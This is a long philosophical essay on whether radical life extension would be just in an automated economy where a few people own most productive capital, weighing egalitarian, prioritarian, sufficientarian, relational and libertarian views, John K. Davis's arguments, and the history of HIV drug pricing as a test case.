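# Radical Life Extension and Justice When Few People Own the Productive Capital

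## Longer lives, owned capital and four questions of fairness

Radical life extension is a proposed medical treatment that would lengthen healthy life far beyond today's maximum of about 120 years. People who had it would still die of accidents and some diseases. No such treatment exists, but philosophers have long debated whether it would be just if only some people could have it. Economists debate an economy in which machines do most of the work, so most income goes to the machines' owners. Each prospect makes the other harder to judge, because a person who lives for 200 years needs an income for that long, and without paid work it would have to come from property or from other people.

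Suppose Vera and Joseph are both sixty and live in such an economy. Vera owns shares in the companies that run the machines and lives on the dividends. Joseph packed boxes in a warehouse until the wages stopped, and his savings will last about eight years. A clinic offers both of them a treatment that adds a century of healthy life. Whether the outcome is fair depends on four questions: who gets the treatment (access), who has enough income to live through the added years (income), what happens to long-lived owners' wealth over time (accumulation), and what is left for people born later (newcomers).

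A society can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a public health service treats everyone free of charge, access is as good as it can be, but Joseph has more than a century to live and only enough money for eight years. If instead the state pays him a decent pension but the treatment costs five million dollars, he never lacks anything he needs to live on, but he dies at 85, a century before Vera.

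Accumulation can still be a problem when Joseph has both the treatment and the pension. Suppose Vera starts with $10 million and reinvests enough for it to grow by 3% a year after inflation. She has about $21 million after 25 years, roughly as long as she could expect to live without the treatment, and about $400 million after 125 years. Joseph, who spends his pension each month, has what he had at the start. His life has not got worse, and if the whole economy also grew by 3% a year, Vera's share of it has not risen. But because Vera has not died, her fortune has not been split among heirs or subjected to estate tax.

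People born later can lose out even where everyone now alive does well. If a country gave every living adult the treatment and a block of shares, a girl born sixty years later would still find every share and field owned by someone in good health, and she might wait more than a century for an inheritance. Another country might give every newborn a stake in its companies but sell the treatment to the highest bidders. That country would treat her fairly at birth, but if she couldn't afford the treatment, she would die a century before her richer classmates.

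### The state of the science

Drugs and genetic interventions have already slowed ageing in species from yeast to non-human primates, as the philosopher Michal Masny notes in *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice*. Some imitate a low-calorie diet, some maintain the number and strength of stem cells, and others act on the genes that govern ageing in cells or on the telomeres that cap chromosomes. In 2009 American laboratories found that one well-known example, the drug rapamycin, lengthened the lives of mice that began taking it at 600 days old, roughly sixty in human terms.

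Masny wrote in 2022 that some of this work had reached human trials or was about to, and could enter ordinary medicine within a decade or two. The human results so far are modest. In CALERIE, an American trial, healthy adults who cut their calories by about 12% for two years improved on several markers of heart and metabolic health. Their ageing slowed by 2 or 3% on one DNA-based measure of its pace, but other DNA-based measures of ageing did not change. As of late 2026, no trial has shown that a drug lengthens human life by slowing ageing, let alone beyond the 122-year record. No trial could have shown this yet, since a gain of twenty years takes decades to observe directly.

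Masny's argument concerns a smaller gain of at least twenty more years of physical, cognitive and reproductive health, which could come from a longer life or from a shorter period of illness at the end of it. Radical life extension is a much larger step, and for now people assume it only to reason about justice.

### Owning capital, and what ownership brings

Productive capital is everything non-human that people use to produce goods and services: machines, software, buildings, patents and, where stated, land. The capital share is the part of all income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that this share has historically moved between 20 and 40% in rich countries, though the share has lately reached 44% in American business outside farming.

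Full automation, in Trammell's sense, requires that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Labour is then unnecessary, but people may go on working, and their wages might even be high. Losing one's wage, as Joseph does in the hard case, is therefore a possible result of full automation but not part of its definition.

Whether capital's share of income rises as machines accumulate depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists call two inputs gross substitutes if accumulating one raises its share of income, and gross complements if accumulating it lowers that share. Hammers and hands are complements because a third hammer adds little for a person with two hands. A robot that needs no operator is more like a substitute, since it can add output without more workers.

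The effect of concentrated ownership also depends on the capital share. Suppose the richest 1% of households own about a third of all capital. If 30% of all income goes to capital, their holdings bring them about 10% of the total. If all income goes to capital, as Trammell expects to result from full automation, the same holdings bring them about a third, and households that own almost nothing receive almost nothing unless somebody pays them.

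A person can receive an asset's income without controlling the asset. A saver in an index fund collects the dividends, while the fund's managers usually cast the votes. Trammell describes family trusts that pass wealth to descendants without the right to spend it quickly, so the heirs receive an income under rules an ancestor wrote. Vera has both the income and the control, so she could vote on whether the machines make medicine or weapons. Two remedies for Joseph also differ in the control they offer. A basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives him money but no say over the machines, while basic capital, an ownership stake for everyone, possibly gives him a vote as well.

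### Who owns what, and who lives longest

The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of US households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since its quarterly series began in 1989 (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the poorer half held 2.3%. The poorer half's share peaked at 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash, because these households own mostly mortgaged homes.

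Household wealth is only a rough guide to productive capital, since it includes homes. Company shares are a better guide, and their ownership is more concentrated. Beren puts the top 1%'s share of corporate equities and mutual funds at about 51%, and the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the bottom half's at 1.1% in the first quarter of the year. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, counts 136,779 households at the very top with $16.2 trillion in shares and funds, which works out at about a quarter of the total. Trammell measures the same pattern with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares.

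These figures are estimates because, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, the detail on who owns what comes from a survey that runs every three years, and statisticians forecast the balance sheets for the quarters since the last one. The figures also count whoever is at the top in a given quarter and do not follow the same families. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that people move in and out of the top group as some companies grow and others shrink. A 32.5% share held by a top 1% with changing members therefore has different implications for accumulation than the same share held by a fixed set of long-lived owners.

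Richer people already tend to live longer. Raj Chetty and colleagues matched American tax and death records for 2001 to 2014 and found that, at forty, men in the top 1% of incomes could expect to live 14.6 years longer than men in the bottom 1%. For women the difference was 10.1 years.

The gap is also fairly new, at least at the top. Bridgman (2025), in *A Century of Super–Rich Longevity*, traced the lifespans of people on six lists of the richest Americans, dating from 1900 to 1985. He compared the men on the lists with white men of the same age, because nearly everyone listed was white. At forty, a man on the 1900 list could expect to live to 67.6, 1.9 years less than the comparison group. A man on the 1985 list could expect to live to 85.0, 7.5 years more. Because the comparison is with average men, it understates the gap between rich and poor. Bridgman's best explanation for the shorter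 lives of the early rich is that they lived in cities with foul air and often died of pneumonia, at a time when doctors could do little for anyone. The rich began to outlive average men only after medicine became more effective. That is a reason to take access seriously, since a treatment for ageing would be far more valuable to those who could buy it.

### Vera and Joseph under five theories of justice

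Calling an arrangement unjust is a more serious charge than calling it unkind. Masny notes that people usually cannot escape a duty of justice by pointing out how burdensome it is, and that failing in such a duty often wrongs somebody. It therefore matters a great deal whether Joseph has a claim to the treatment and to an income, or can only hope that others will be generous. Philosophers disagree about this and about which of the four questions matters most.

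Strict egalitarians hold that fairness requires equal shares. They see something unjust in Vera's position compared with Joseph's even if he is comfortable, and if only she has the treatment, the injustice grows by a century of life. Their view has a well-known difficulty. If there is no way to treat Joseph, banning Vera's treatment makes the two more equal but benefits nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, and John K. Davis's argument about people who cannot afford life extension depends on it.

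Prioritarians avoid the difficulty because they do not care about the gap itself, and they object to accumulation only for its effects on people who have less. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Joseph therefore comes first, both for the treatment and for the money to live on afterwards, and Vera's dividends are an obvious source of that money. But a prioritarian would stop raising her taxes once further increases reduced what Joseph received, and would let her live to 185 if that left him no worse off.

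Sufficientarians ask whether everyone has enough, which here depends on how many years are enough. The bioethicist John Harris proposed that some length of life, perhaps 70 or 80 years, normally gives a person a fair share of opportunities, so doctors who must choose between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old should save the 20-year-old. On that view, Vera and Joseph each have a claim to reach about 80 but not to live for the century after it.

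Masny thinks a fixed age is too crude and defines a complete life as one with a satisfactory amount of every basic good, including achievements, loving relationships, social contribution, recognition and pleasure. Poverty makes people choose between these goods. Someone with little money or free time may have to give up a family to finish an education, or the other way round. Many people therefore lack a complete life even at 80, and longer health would let them pursue the goods one after another. Masny concludes that justice requires us to develop the treatment and make it available to everyone unconditionally. One of Masny's examples of limited opportunity is an Amazon warehouse worker who moves items between containers. That is roughly Joseph's old job, so on this argument Joseph has a stronger claim than Vera.

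But Masny supposes a gain of at least twenty healthy years and examines its effects with everything else held constant. Once a person has had sufficient opportunities, the appeal to sufficiency no longer applies, so it is hard to see how it could support a full century for Vera. In Joseph's economy, other things do not stay constant. The treatment gives him time, but on Masny's account the goods of a complete life also cost money, and his income has stopped. If sufficiency justifies giving him the treatment, it seems to justify giving him an income as well.

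Relational egalitarians think justice concerns whether people stand as equals, without domination, and that the size of their shares matters mainly for its effect on that. Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is the best-known statement of this view. A relational egalitarian would ask who pays Joseph and who can stop paying him. If he lives on Vera's charity, he must keep her favor, and because of the treatment he must do so for a century or more. If his income is a legal right and her wealth buys her no extra political influence, the gap in their wealth may not matter much. The difference between income and control matters more to this theory than to the others, because a generous basic income could leave every decision about the machines with Vera.

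On the libertarian view, no distribution of wealth is just or unjust in itself. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that holdings are just if people acquired them justly and transferred them voluntarily, and that past violations should be rectified. If Vera came by her shares honestly, Joseph has no claim on them, and a tax to pay for his treatment takes what is hers. Nozick also considered a medical researcher who makes a new drug and will sell it only on their own terms. He thought the researcher does no wrong, since other people are no worse off than if the drug had never existed.

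Even so, Nozick put a limit on ownership that bears on the girl born sixty years later. Nobody may appropriate something if that leaves others worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use, so a person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. Unlike machines and medicines, land was not made by anyone, and if the first owners never die, it is unclear whether people born later are in the position of the researcher's customers or of the travellers at the water hole.

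## Davis's argument about people who cannot afford life extension

Nozick would let the inventor of a drug sell it on any terms. John K. Davis, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, also thinks rich people should be free to buy life extension before others can, but he thinks the buyers then owe something to people who cannot pay. In *New Methuselahs* (2018) he argues that society should develop the treatment without waiting until everyone can have it, and should subsidise it for as many people as it can.

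Davis divides people into three groups. The Haves can afford the treatment and take it. The Have-nots cannot afford it. The Will-nots are as well off as the Haves but turn it down, and there may be many of them. The John Templeton Foundation's profile of Davis's work cites surveys in which a slight majority of people said they would not extend their lives. Davis told the Foundation that the first drugs would probably make inequality worse, because only a few people could get them for a time. Davis also said there may be no way to develop life extension without such a period.

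On the podcast LEVITY (2024), Davis said a society could promote life extension, slow it down or prohibit it. He favours promoting it. Overpopulation worries him most, and he would make people who take the treatment accept a limit on how many children they have. The complaint that bears on Vera and Joseph is that some people will live much longer than others because they are rich.

### What the Have-nots lose

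In *Four Ways Life Extension will Change Our Relationship with Death*, Davis argues that life extension makes death worse for people without access to it, the Have-nots, even if they live exactly as long as people do now. Davis thinks a Have-not who dies at 80 may be distressed to know that richer people will live for another century. The Have-not's death may also be worse in itself, a harm that Davis calls the death burden.

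Davis draws on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who holds that death is worse the more years it takes from someone, so dying at nine is worse than dying at 90. In the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer*, a short statement of the argument, Davis imagines a person who dies at 80 in a city where people in a richer neighbourhood live to 190. This person might have reached 90 without the treatment, so death could be said to have taken either ten years or 110. Davis suggests that the right measure is perhaps the number of years the treatment would give, multiplied by the chance of getting it. By that measure, a 20% chance of an extra 100 years makes a person's death worse by 20 years.

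To check the measure, suppose 100 people enter a lottery and 20 of them win an extra century of life each. The winners gain 2,000 years in total. Each of the 80 losers has a death that is worse by 20 years, for a total of 1,600. More generally, if a share *p* of the people win *G* years each, the average gain is *pG* and the average added burden is *p*(1 − *p*)*G*, which is always smaller. But the difference becomes proportionally smaller as winners become rarer. With one winner in 100, the gain is 100 years and the burden is 99, so a little distress would make the burden larger than the gain. Counting a year of worse death as equal to a year of life also seems too generous to the losers, since they live as long as they did before.

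Unlike a lottery, a price of five million dollars makes Vera certain to get the treatment and leaves Joseph no chance, so on Davis's measure Joseph's death is no worse than it was before anyone invented the treatment. This implies that a society that gave him a one-in-five chance would harm him more than one that shut him out completely, which looks backwards. The obvious repair is to count the years Joseph would have had if other people had given him what they owed him. But measuring the harm would then require first deciding what they owed him, which depends partly on whether Vera's wealth is rightfully hers.

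### Why Davis would not ban the treatment

Davis, following the philosopher Richard Arneson, considers a ban on the treatment unjust because it would be levelling down. He points out that most of us reject levelling down in other cases. There are not enough organs for everyone who needs a transplant, but nobody thinks we should stop transplanting them.

The charge of levelling down is not enough on its own, because by Davis's own account a ban would benefit the Have-nots by sparing them the distress and the worse death. He also needs a premise about how much the Have-nots must gain to justify taking something from the Haves. He had already given one in *Collective suttee* (2004). Suttee is the practice of killing a widow on her husband's funeral pyre, and Davis uses the word for a policy of stopping some people from outliving the rest. His premise is that taking from those who have something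 is unjustified if those who lack it gain only marginally, or not at all. He concluded that the Have-nots' burdens were "likely to be too small" to justify denying others decades or centuries of life.

That judgement depends on quantities, and it could change if the burdens were larger. *New Methuselahs* keeps the same structure. Of the rights Davis considers there, the rights to equality and self-determination favour neither promoting life extension nor holding it back, while the right against harm favours holding it back. He then weighs that right against the welfare that longer lives would bring, and concludes in favour of promotion. Writing for the World Economic Forum, he makes a related point about John Stuart Mill's view that society may limit people's liberty to stop them harming others. Davis replies that not every harm justifies such a limit. Expensive drugs that help people reach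 a normal old age also make death slightly worse for those who cannot afford them, but nobody would ban those drugs.

Davis adds that a ban might hurt the Have-nots themselves by delaying the day when the treatment is cheap enough for everyone. Television sets, for example, were once a luxury for the wealthy, and now poor families own them.

John Harris, the bioethicist who proposed 70 or 80 years as a fair share of life, had already made much of this argument in a lecture, *Intimations of Immortality* (Harris, 2002). He predicted "parallel populations" of mortals and near-immortals, both within rich countries and in different parts of the world. He found the prospect undesirable but doubted that justice required anyone to prevent it. Doctors do not refuse to treat one twin's curable cancer because the other twin's is incurable, or refuse one patient a kidney because they lack kidneys for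 all. Harris called this principle "no dogs in mangers", after the fable of the dog that keeps the cattle from hay it cannot eat itself. By this time he also opposed holding people to a fair share of years, because once an effective treatment existed, enforcing one would mean killing healthy people who wanted to go on living.

### What the Haves owe

Neither philosopher thinks the absence of a ban settles the matter. Harris said that justice demands "strenuous and realistic efforts" to share the benefits. He thought society's duty to provide life extension depends on what kind of good extra life is. Saving a life only ever postpones a death, so a treatment that postpones death by a century looks like a life-saving one. In that case society must provide it to as many people as it can afford, and must select them fairly. If it is a luxury, like an expensive car, society has no duty to provide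 it. Either way, Harris saw no objection to people buying it with their own money.

Davis argues that justice requires society to subsidise access to life extension as far as it can afford to. He expects the Haves to pay somewhat more tax so that Have-nots can have the treatment, but he does not think the Haves should have to wait until that happens.

It is less clear what the duty rests on. In ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, where Davis defends limits on births, he suggests that a person's right to treatment may cover only the help they need to live a normal lifespan. If so, Joseph's right to life gives him no claim to the extra century. His claim would have to come from equality, because once some people have the treatment, it is unfair that others cannot afford it. That claim depends heavily on how the Haves got their money, which Davis does not discuss in his short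 statements of the argument.

The newest restatement of the position, *The ethics case for longevity science* (Han and de Magalhães, 2026), leaves the same gap. Han and de Magalhães argue that society should deal with unfair access when it distributes a treatment, through regulation, subsidies and public investment, and not by halting research. They draw on John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. They argue that people who did not know whether their best years would come early or late in life would want research that protects the whole span. That is a fair use of Rawls's idea, but the same people would not know whether they were Vera or Joseph either, so they would also care who owned the machines. De Magalhães has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientific officer of a biotechnology company,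 YouthBio Therapeutics, but this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

### Whether the money could do more good elsewhere

One reply, which Davis calls the pressing needs objection, is that before rich people extend their lives, society should bring the poor up to a middle-class standard and cure the diseases that kill people early. Davis accepts that those needs may be more urgent, but he distinguishes a total planner, who arranges the distribution of all of a society's goods, from partial planners, who control only some of it. Politicians, officials and private citizens are all partial planners. A total planner might rightly spend nothing on life extension, but a partial planner, Davis says, has to seek justice in a world that is already partly unjust, and may do so by funding life extension.

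The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in a review of *New Methuselahs* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks this distinction shields too much from criticism. Someone who believes their country spends too much on its army and too little on schools can say so without having a plan for every school. Likewise, we can judge that a billionaire who funds life extension or space travel could have done more good by fighting poverty, as Bill Gates has, even if the money is the billionaire's to spend. Agar compares such spending to buying a fleet of Porsches, which keeps car workers in Stuttgart employed but is not the best moral use of the money.

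This is a criticism of how owners spend, and Agar does not conclude that anyone should stop them. A second doubt is more serious for Davis's position. If the first treatments are very expensive, Agar says, giving the Have-nots access may take "a good deal more" than a surcharge on rejuvenated billionaires. The duty to subsidise might then be real but do little to widen access.

Masny considers a version of the pressing needs objection which says that people with short or lopsided lives are mostly victims of poverty, discrimination and exclusion. On this view, extra healthy years might act like a painkiller, hiding how serious these problems are and weakening the motive to solve them. Masny replies that poverty is unlikely to end soon, so it is right to relieve its effects in the meantime. Withholding the treatment to keep suffering visible would be like refusing cancer patients today's imperfect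 drugs to speed up the search for a cure. Masny wants ageing research to compete with anti-poverty programmes for money based on how much each improves people's opportunities, not to take all of their funding.

Masny's conclusion is stronger than Davis's in that Masny derives the duty to develop healthspan extension and distribute it widely from any plausible principle of fair shares, and does not accept high cost as an excuse, whereas Davis excuses a society that cannot afford to pay. It is weaker in that Masny defends developing and distributing the treatment together. If a society were going to sell the treatment only to people like Vera, who mostly have enough opportunities already, it would have little reason to develop it under Masny's argument, but should still do so under Davis's.

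Davis directs the subsidy to those who cannot pay, while Masny would give the treatment to everyone without conditions. Masny argues that officials could hardly judge whether someone had already had the chance of a complete life, and that the test would be intrusive and stigmatise those who passed it. Advocates of a basic income make the same case against means-tested benefits.

### Unequal ageing before and after the treatment

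Colin Farrelly, a political philosopher who agrees with Davis that society should fund this research aggressively, thinks the argument starts in the wrong place. Davis asks what would happen if only some people could live for centuries. Farrelly starts from the fact that people already age very unequally. Children born with progeria, a genetic disease that affects about one in four million, age so fast that they live 13 or 14 years on average. About one person in 6,000 in industrialised countries reaches 100, helped by genes that delay disease. Farrelly says we could call the people who live a century free of disease the Haves and nearly everyone else the Have-nots. A drug that slowed ageing would give ordinary people some of the protection against disease that a few now inherit.

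Farrelly also doubts that anyone can say much about a future in which people live for centuries, since nobody could confirm that a treatment adds centuries until centuries had passed. The first drugs to slow ageing will more likely resemble metformin, a cheap, off-patent diabetes medicine, and will add healthy years, with longer life as a by-product.

This is a good answer to people who think life extension would make a fair world unfair, but a weaker answer to the worry about ownership. Nobody sells the genes that help people reach 100, and nobody can withhold them from a person who misses a payment. Farrelly's cheap drug also avoids the problem of access partly because it offers less. Joseph will probably get a pill that adds ten healthy years for a few dollars. Access is a harder problem when a treatment adds a century and somebody owns it.

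Even if everyone gets the same treatment, poor people may gain fewer years from it. Tom Walker (2022), in *Justice and Biogerontology*, points out that the rich outlive the poor largely because of differences in environment and behaviour. A drug that acts on the body's biology does not reduce air pollution or make work safer.

Walker then asks what this would do to a state pension that today's workers pay for. Imagine a society with equal numbers of rich and poor people, a pension age of 65, and average lifespans of 85 for the rich and 75 for the poor. A new treatment adds 20 years for the rich and five for the poor. To keep the total number of pension years the same, the government has to raise the pension age to about 77.5.

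| | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifespan before | 85 | 75 |
| Years of pension before | 20 | 10 |
| Average lifespan after | 105 | 80 |
| Years of pension after | 27.5 | 2.5 |

Everyone in this society has access to the treatment and lives longer, but the poor work 12.5 years more and lose three-quarters of their pension, and their contributions help pay for the longer retirements of the rich. Davis's duty to subsidise would be fulfilled before the pension age went up, so it cannot be the only duty. Walker says that such effects are foreseeable and count against state funding for research on ageing, but not that the state should refuse to fund it. These effects might also be a reason to spend the same money on reducing whatever makes the poor die earlier.

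### When the Haves own the machines

Davis defines his groups by whether people can afford the treatment. Joseph fits none of these groups if the state offers him the treatment free and he refuses it because his savings will last eight years. He is no longer a Have-not, since he has access, and he is not a Will-not, since Will-nots are as well off as Haves.

The omission matters little in an economy with jobs, because people can work to support themselves during the added years. Harris expected the long-lived to keep working and paying into pensions. Masny thinks longer healthspans would help poor people move up economically, because they would have time to save for an education and then many more years to profit from it. Both expectations fail if machines have ended wages. If the treatment costs $50,000 and a modest life costs $30,000 a year, a century of living costs 60 times as much as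 the treatment, and a society that pays only for the treatment has met a small part of Joseph's need.

The machines also complicate the claim that Have-nots merely fail to gain, because Joseph has lost his wage, and some of that money may now be reaching Vera as dividends. We usually accept losses from fair competition. A baker who loses customers to a better baker has no claim against the rival, partly because the baker can find other work. Under full automation there may be no other work, and the loss is permanent, or in Joseph's case lasts for a century.

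This still does not justify a ban. Joseph lost his wage to the machines, so banning the treatment would leave him just as poor, and Vera would die sooner. The organ comparison holds to that extent. But it fails as a guide to what Joseph can claim, because kidneys are scarce for reasons nobody controls, whereas a treatment that machines can make may be scarce only because its owner charges a high price.

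The objection to levelling down does not justify leaving Vera's money untaxed either. Taking years from her helps nobody, but a tax on her dividends can pay for Joseph's treatment and his rent. The premise of *Collective suttee* is that taking from the Haves is wrong when the Have-nots gain little, but here the Have-nots might gain a century each. A defender of Vera's holdings needs a different argument, such as Nozick's, that she acquired them justly.

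What a society can afford then depends on whose money counts. Suppose an economy of 1,000 people produces $100 million a year, all of it goes to owners of capital, and they own that capital in the proportions in which Americans now own household wealth. The top ten people receive about $32.5 million a year, and the poorer half receive $2.3 million, or $4,600 each. If the treatment costs $20,000 a year, people in the poorer half cannot buy it, but treating all 500 of them costs $10 million, which is 10% of the economy's income and about 31% of what the top ten receive. If the treatment costs $250,000 a year, treating everybody would take $250 million, which no tax could raise, so Davis's limit on the duty excuses the society. At $20,000 the society has enough money, and the obstacle is that the top ten people may not agree to give it up.

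In *New Methuselahs*, Davis considers this possibility and asks whether it would be right to deny life extension to everyone if we were sure that many Haves would neglect their duty. By the logic of levelling down, it would not, because the denial would add the Haves' losses to those of the Have-nots. But it matters why the Haves would neglect their duty. In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, the philosopher Michael Blake (2025) argues that unequal lifespans could themselves weaken the willingness to share. Citizens of a democracy sometimes have to accept less than they could get, and they learn to do this partly by recognising their own lives in other people's. Rich and poor both know roughly what it means to turn 30 or 50. If the rich expect to live to 160 and the poor to 80, a fiftieth birthday means something different to each, and the rich may come to see the poor as a different kind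 of creature.

Blake gives no measurements of this effect, and none could exist yet. Blake cites only research on wealth, which suggests that very rich people tend to attribute poverty to some defect in the poor. Blake does not consider the danger a decisive reason to condemn life extension. But it weakens Davis's position, because Davis relies on the Haves to pay the subsidy, and the treatment might make them less willing to pay it.

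Joseph might depend on others for the treatment itself as well as for his income. Harris thought that people already alive would probably need repeated treatments. If so, whoever pays for them could stop in year forty, and Joseph would begin to age again. An inalienable right to the treatment, or enough shares to pay for it, would protect him in a way that a yearly grant from Vera would not.

Concentrated ownership could also reopen the question of a ban. Davis wrote for the World Economic Forum that it would be far more unjust if the rich lived for extra decades or centuries and gained "more time to consolidate their advantages". If Vera uses her extra century to buy up what Joseph's neighbours still own, or to choose the politicians who set his pension, her longer life makes him worse off. A ban would then benefit him, perhaps a good deal, so it would no longer be levelling down.

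A natural answer is that a government strong enough to stop the owners from buying the treatment could also tax them, which would do Joseph more good. I find no flaw in this answer when a society already has the treatment.

The case against a ban is less convincing before the treatment exists, because a parliament might find it easier to cut off research funds now than to tax people who have had fifty extra years to gather wealth and influence. The case therefore depends on the assumption that governments will still be able to tax and regulate owners who have stopped ageing. Han and de Magalhães answer a similar worry about powerful people who never retire by recommending term limits and elections. Those remedies work for public office but not for shareholders, who do not serve terms.

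Concentrated ownership also weakens Davis's excuse for partial planners. He can say that a philosopher or an official controls too little to be responsible for the whole distribution of goods. But ten people who own a third of the machines are much closer to being total planners, who by Davis's own account might have to meet other needs first.

None of this shows whether Vera's ownership is just. Davis's conclusion about a ban would be the same if she had built the machines, inherited them or stolen them, and only the amount she owes Joseph would change. To judge whether her ownership is just, one would need to know how she acquired the machines and how her ownership affects other people.

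The hope that prices will fall is also tied to wages. Television sets became cheap in countries where most households had money to spend, and manufacturers earned more from millions of cheap sets than from a few expensive ones. Han and de Magalhães expect an especially strong incentive to widen the market for anti-ageing drugs, because everybody ages. But 500 people with $4,600 a year each can buy little beyond food and rent, however much they want to live. A lower price for them would depend on somebody else being willing to pay the manufacturers or able to overrule their patents.

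## How HIV drugs reached people who could not afford them

Some governments overruled the patents on HIV drugs, and foreign donors paid the manufacturers. HIV attacks the immune system and, without treatment, usually kills within about a decade. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus multiplying, and people who take them every day can live close to a normal lifespan. The drugs began as a treatment for people in rich countries, so their history is a fair test of Davis's expectation that life-extending treatments become cheap enough for everyone.

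*The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) reports that the first of these drugs, zidovudine, cost $8,000 a year in 1988. Combinations of three drugs, which turned HIV into a chronic illness, reached patients in rich countries in late 1996 and cost $10,000 to $12,000 a year. For the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), Perez-Casas, Mace and colleagues (2001) tracked the price of one standard combination in *Accessing ARVs*. In May 2000 the cheapest patented version in the world cost $10,439 a year. By August 2001 the Indian company Ranbaxy was offering a copy for $287 a year.

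The price is now lower still. In October 2025 the Global Fund, which pools donors' money to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, listed a newer and better combination at $8.60 for 90 daily tablets, or about $35 a year. The price in South Africa's own tender was about $29 a year, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative, or CHAI (2025).

| | Yearly price per patient | People on treatment |
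|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | $10,000 to $12,000 | Few outside rich countries |
| 2001–2002 | $287 to $350 (generic offers) | About 300,000 |
| 2007 | About $90 | About 3 million |
| 2016 | $100 | 17 million |
| 2025 | About $35 | 32.1 million |

The 2007 price and the first two patient counts come from *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices*, and both counts cover only poorer countries. The worldwide counts come from MSF (2016) and UNAIDS's *Global HIV Factsheet* (2026).

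The price was higher in 2016 than in 2007 because the drugs had improved. Many of the early cheap combinations contained stavudine, which damages cells over time. In 2009 the World Health Organization advised poorer countries to stop using it, but Ford and colleagues report that many were slow to switch because the replacement cost more. As a result, many poor patients spent years taking a drug that doctors in rich countries had largely stopped prescribing.

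Davis was right about the price, but the treatment did not reach everyone quickly. UNAIDS estimates in its *Global AIDS Brief* (2026) that 24% of people with HIV were on treatment in 2010, 47% in 2015 and 78% in 2025. The drugs took about twenty years to reach half of the people who needed them. Nearly nine million people still go without, and 570,000 died of AIDS-related causes in 2025.

### How many people died waiting

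Estimates of the deaths caused by the delay are rough, and the best known covers only South Africa. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) compared the number of people treated there between 2000 and 2005 with the number the government could feasibly have treated, and concluded that the shortfall caused more than 330,000 deaths. Cheap copies of the drugs were already on offer, but President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government held treatment back. The figure therefore measures the harm from bad policy more than from high prices.

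Roughly ten million people died of AIDS between 1997 and 2003, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Many would have died even if the drugs had been free, because they lived far from any clinic that could test and treat them. If timely treatment would have saved a third of the ten million, the delay caused more than three million deaths.

Waiting also harmed people who eventually got the drugs. In 2011 some donors still favoured starting treatment late to save money. Ford and colleagues calculated that this saved about $300 per patient, while a 20-year-old who started late could expect to live eight years less than one who started earlier.

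### What brought the price down

At first, many experts at UN agencies, universities and major donors argued that HIV treatment was too expensive and too complicated for Africa, and that the money would do more good if spent on preventing infections. This was the pressing needs objection in practice. It took the price as given, a mistake that Davis's partial planners might watch for. A million dollars treats 100 people for a year at $10,000 each, but more than 28,000 at $35 each. Most of the difference was what the patent owners charged, which other people could change.

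Patient groups in Thailand, Brazil, South Africa, India, Kenya and Uganda were the first to challenge the price of HIV drugs, joining with doctors and charities to argue that it was unjustified. *A Revolution in Treatment for Hepatitis C Infection* recounts that drug companies had resisted such pressure since 1997, citing trade agreements, the law and their custom of charging one price worldwide. In South Africa, 39 companies sued the government over a law that let it import cheaper medicines. After protests around the world, they dropped the case in April 2001.

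Indian companies could make the drugs the campaigners needed. Indian law at the time allowed patents on a way of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so a company that found another way could sell a copy. The World Trade Organization's agreement on patents, known as TRIPS, required its members to grant 20-year patents on medicines, but India had until 2005 to comply. TRIPS also lets a government license a patented product without the owner's consent, and in November 2001 the members declared that governments could use this power to protect public health. Brazil and Thailand had already built up public factories that made some of the drugs for a fraction of what the patent owners charged. In 2000 the combination that cost $10,439 from its patent owners cost $2,767 in Brazil.

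Perez-Casas and colleagues show that prices fell when copies appeared. The Indian company Cipla offered the combination for $800 and then, in February 2001, for $350, while the patent owners cut their price to $931 and then to $712. The account by Ford and colleagues may favour the campaigners, since Ford worked for MSF, which campaigned for cheaper drugs, but the timing of these cuts supports it.

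Copying lowered prices most when several companies made the same drug. Three Indian companies offered lamivudine, the cheapest at $91 a year, while GlaxoSmithKline charged $234. Only one offered abacavir, and it charged $2,628, nearly twice GlaxoSmithKline's price. The only Indian version of ritonavir cost more than five times as much as the original.

Countries did not always get the low prices that were on offer. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* compares what a year of one combination cost in several countries in May 2001 and May 2002. In Haiti the price fell from $12,569 to $1,484, but in Mexico it barely moved from $3,900, and in El Salvador it was still $5,583. Around this time, only about 300,000 of the six million people who could have benefited from the drugs were taking them. A person living on a dollar or two a day cannot afford $350 a year, or even $140.

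Donors closed most of that gap. From 2003 the Global Fund and PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme, paid for treatment on a scale that no patient group could have managed. The number of people on treatment in poorer countries rose about tenfold in five years. Large, reliable orders also gave manufacturers a reason to invest and bid against each other. The Global Fund (2023) used competitive tenders to cut the price of its main combination by 25%, to under $45 a year. UNAIDS's *Evidence reveals cross-country price variation for the procurement of HIV treatment* (2026) found that international buyers pay less on average for standard drugs than governments buying for themselves. South Africa has more patients than any other country, enough to get lower prices by buying on its own.

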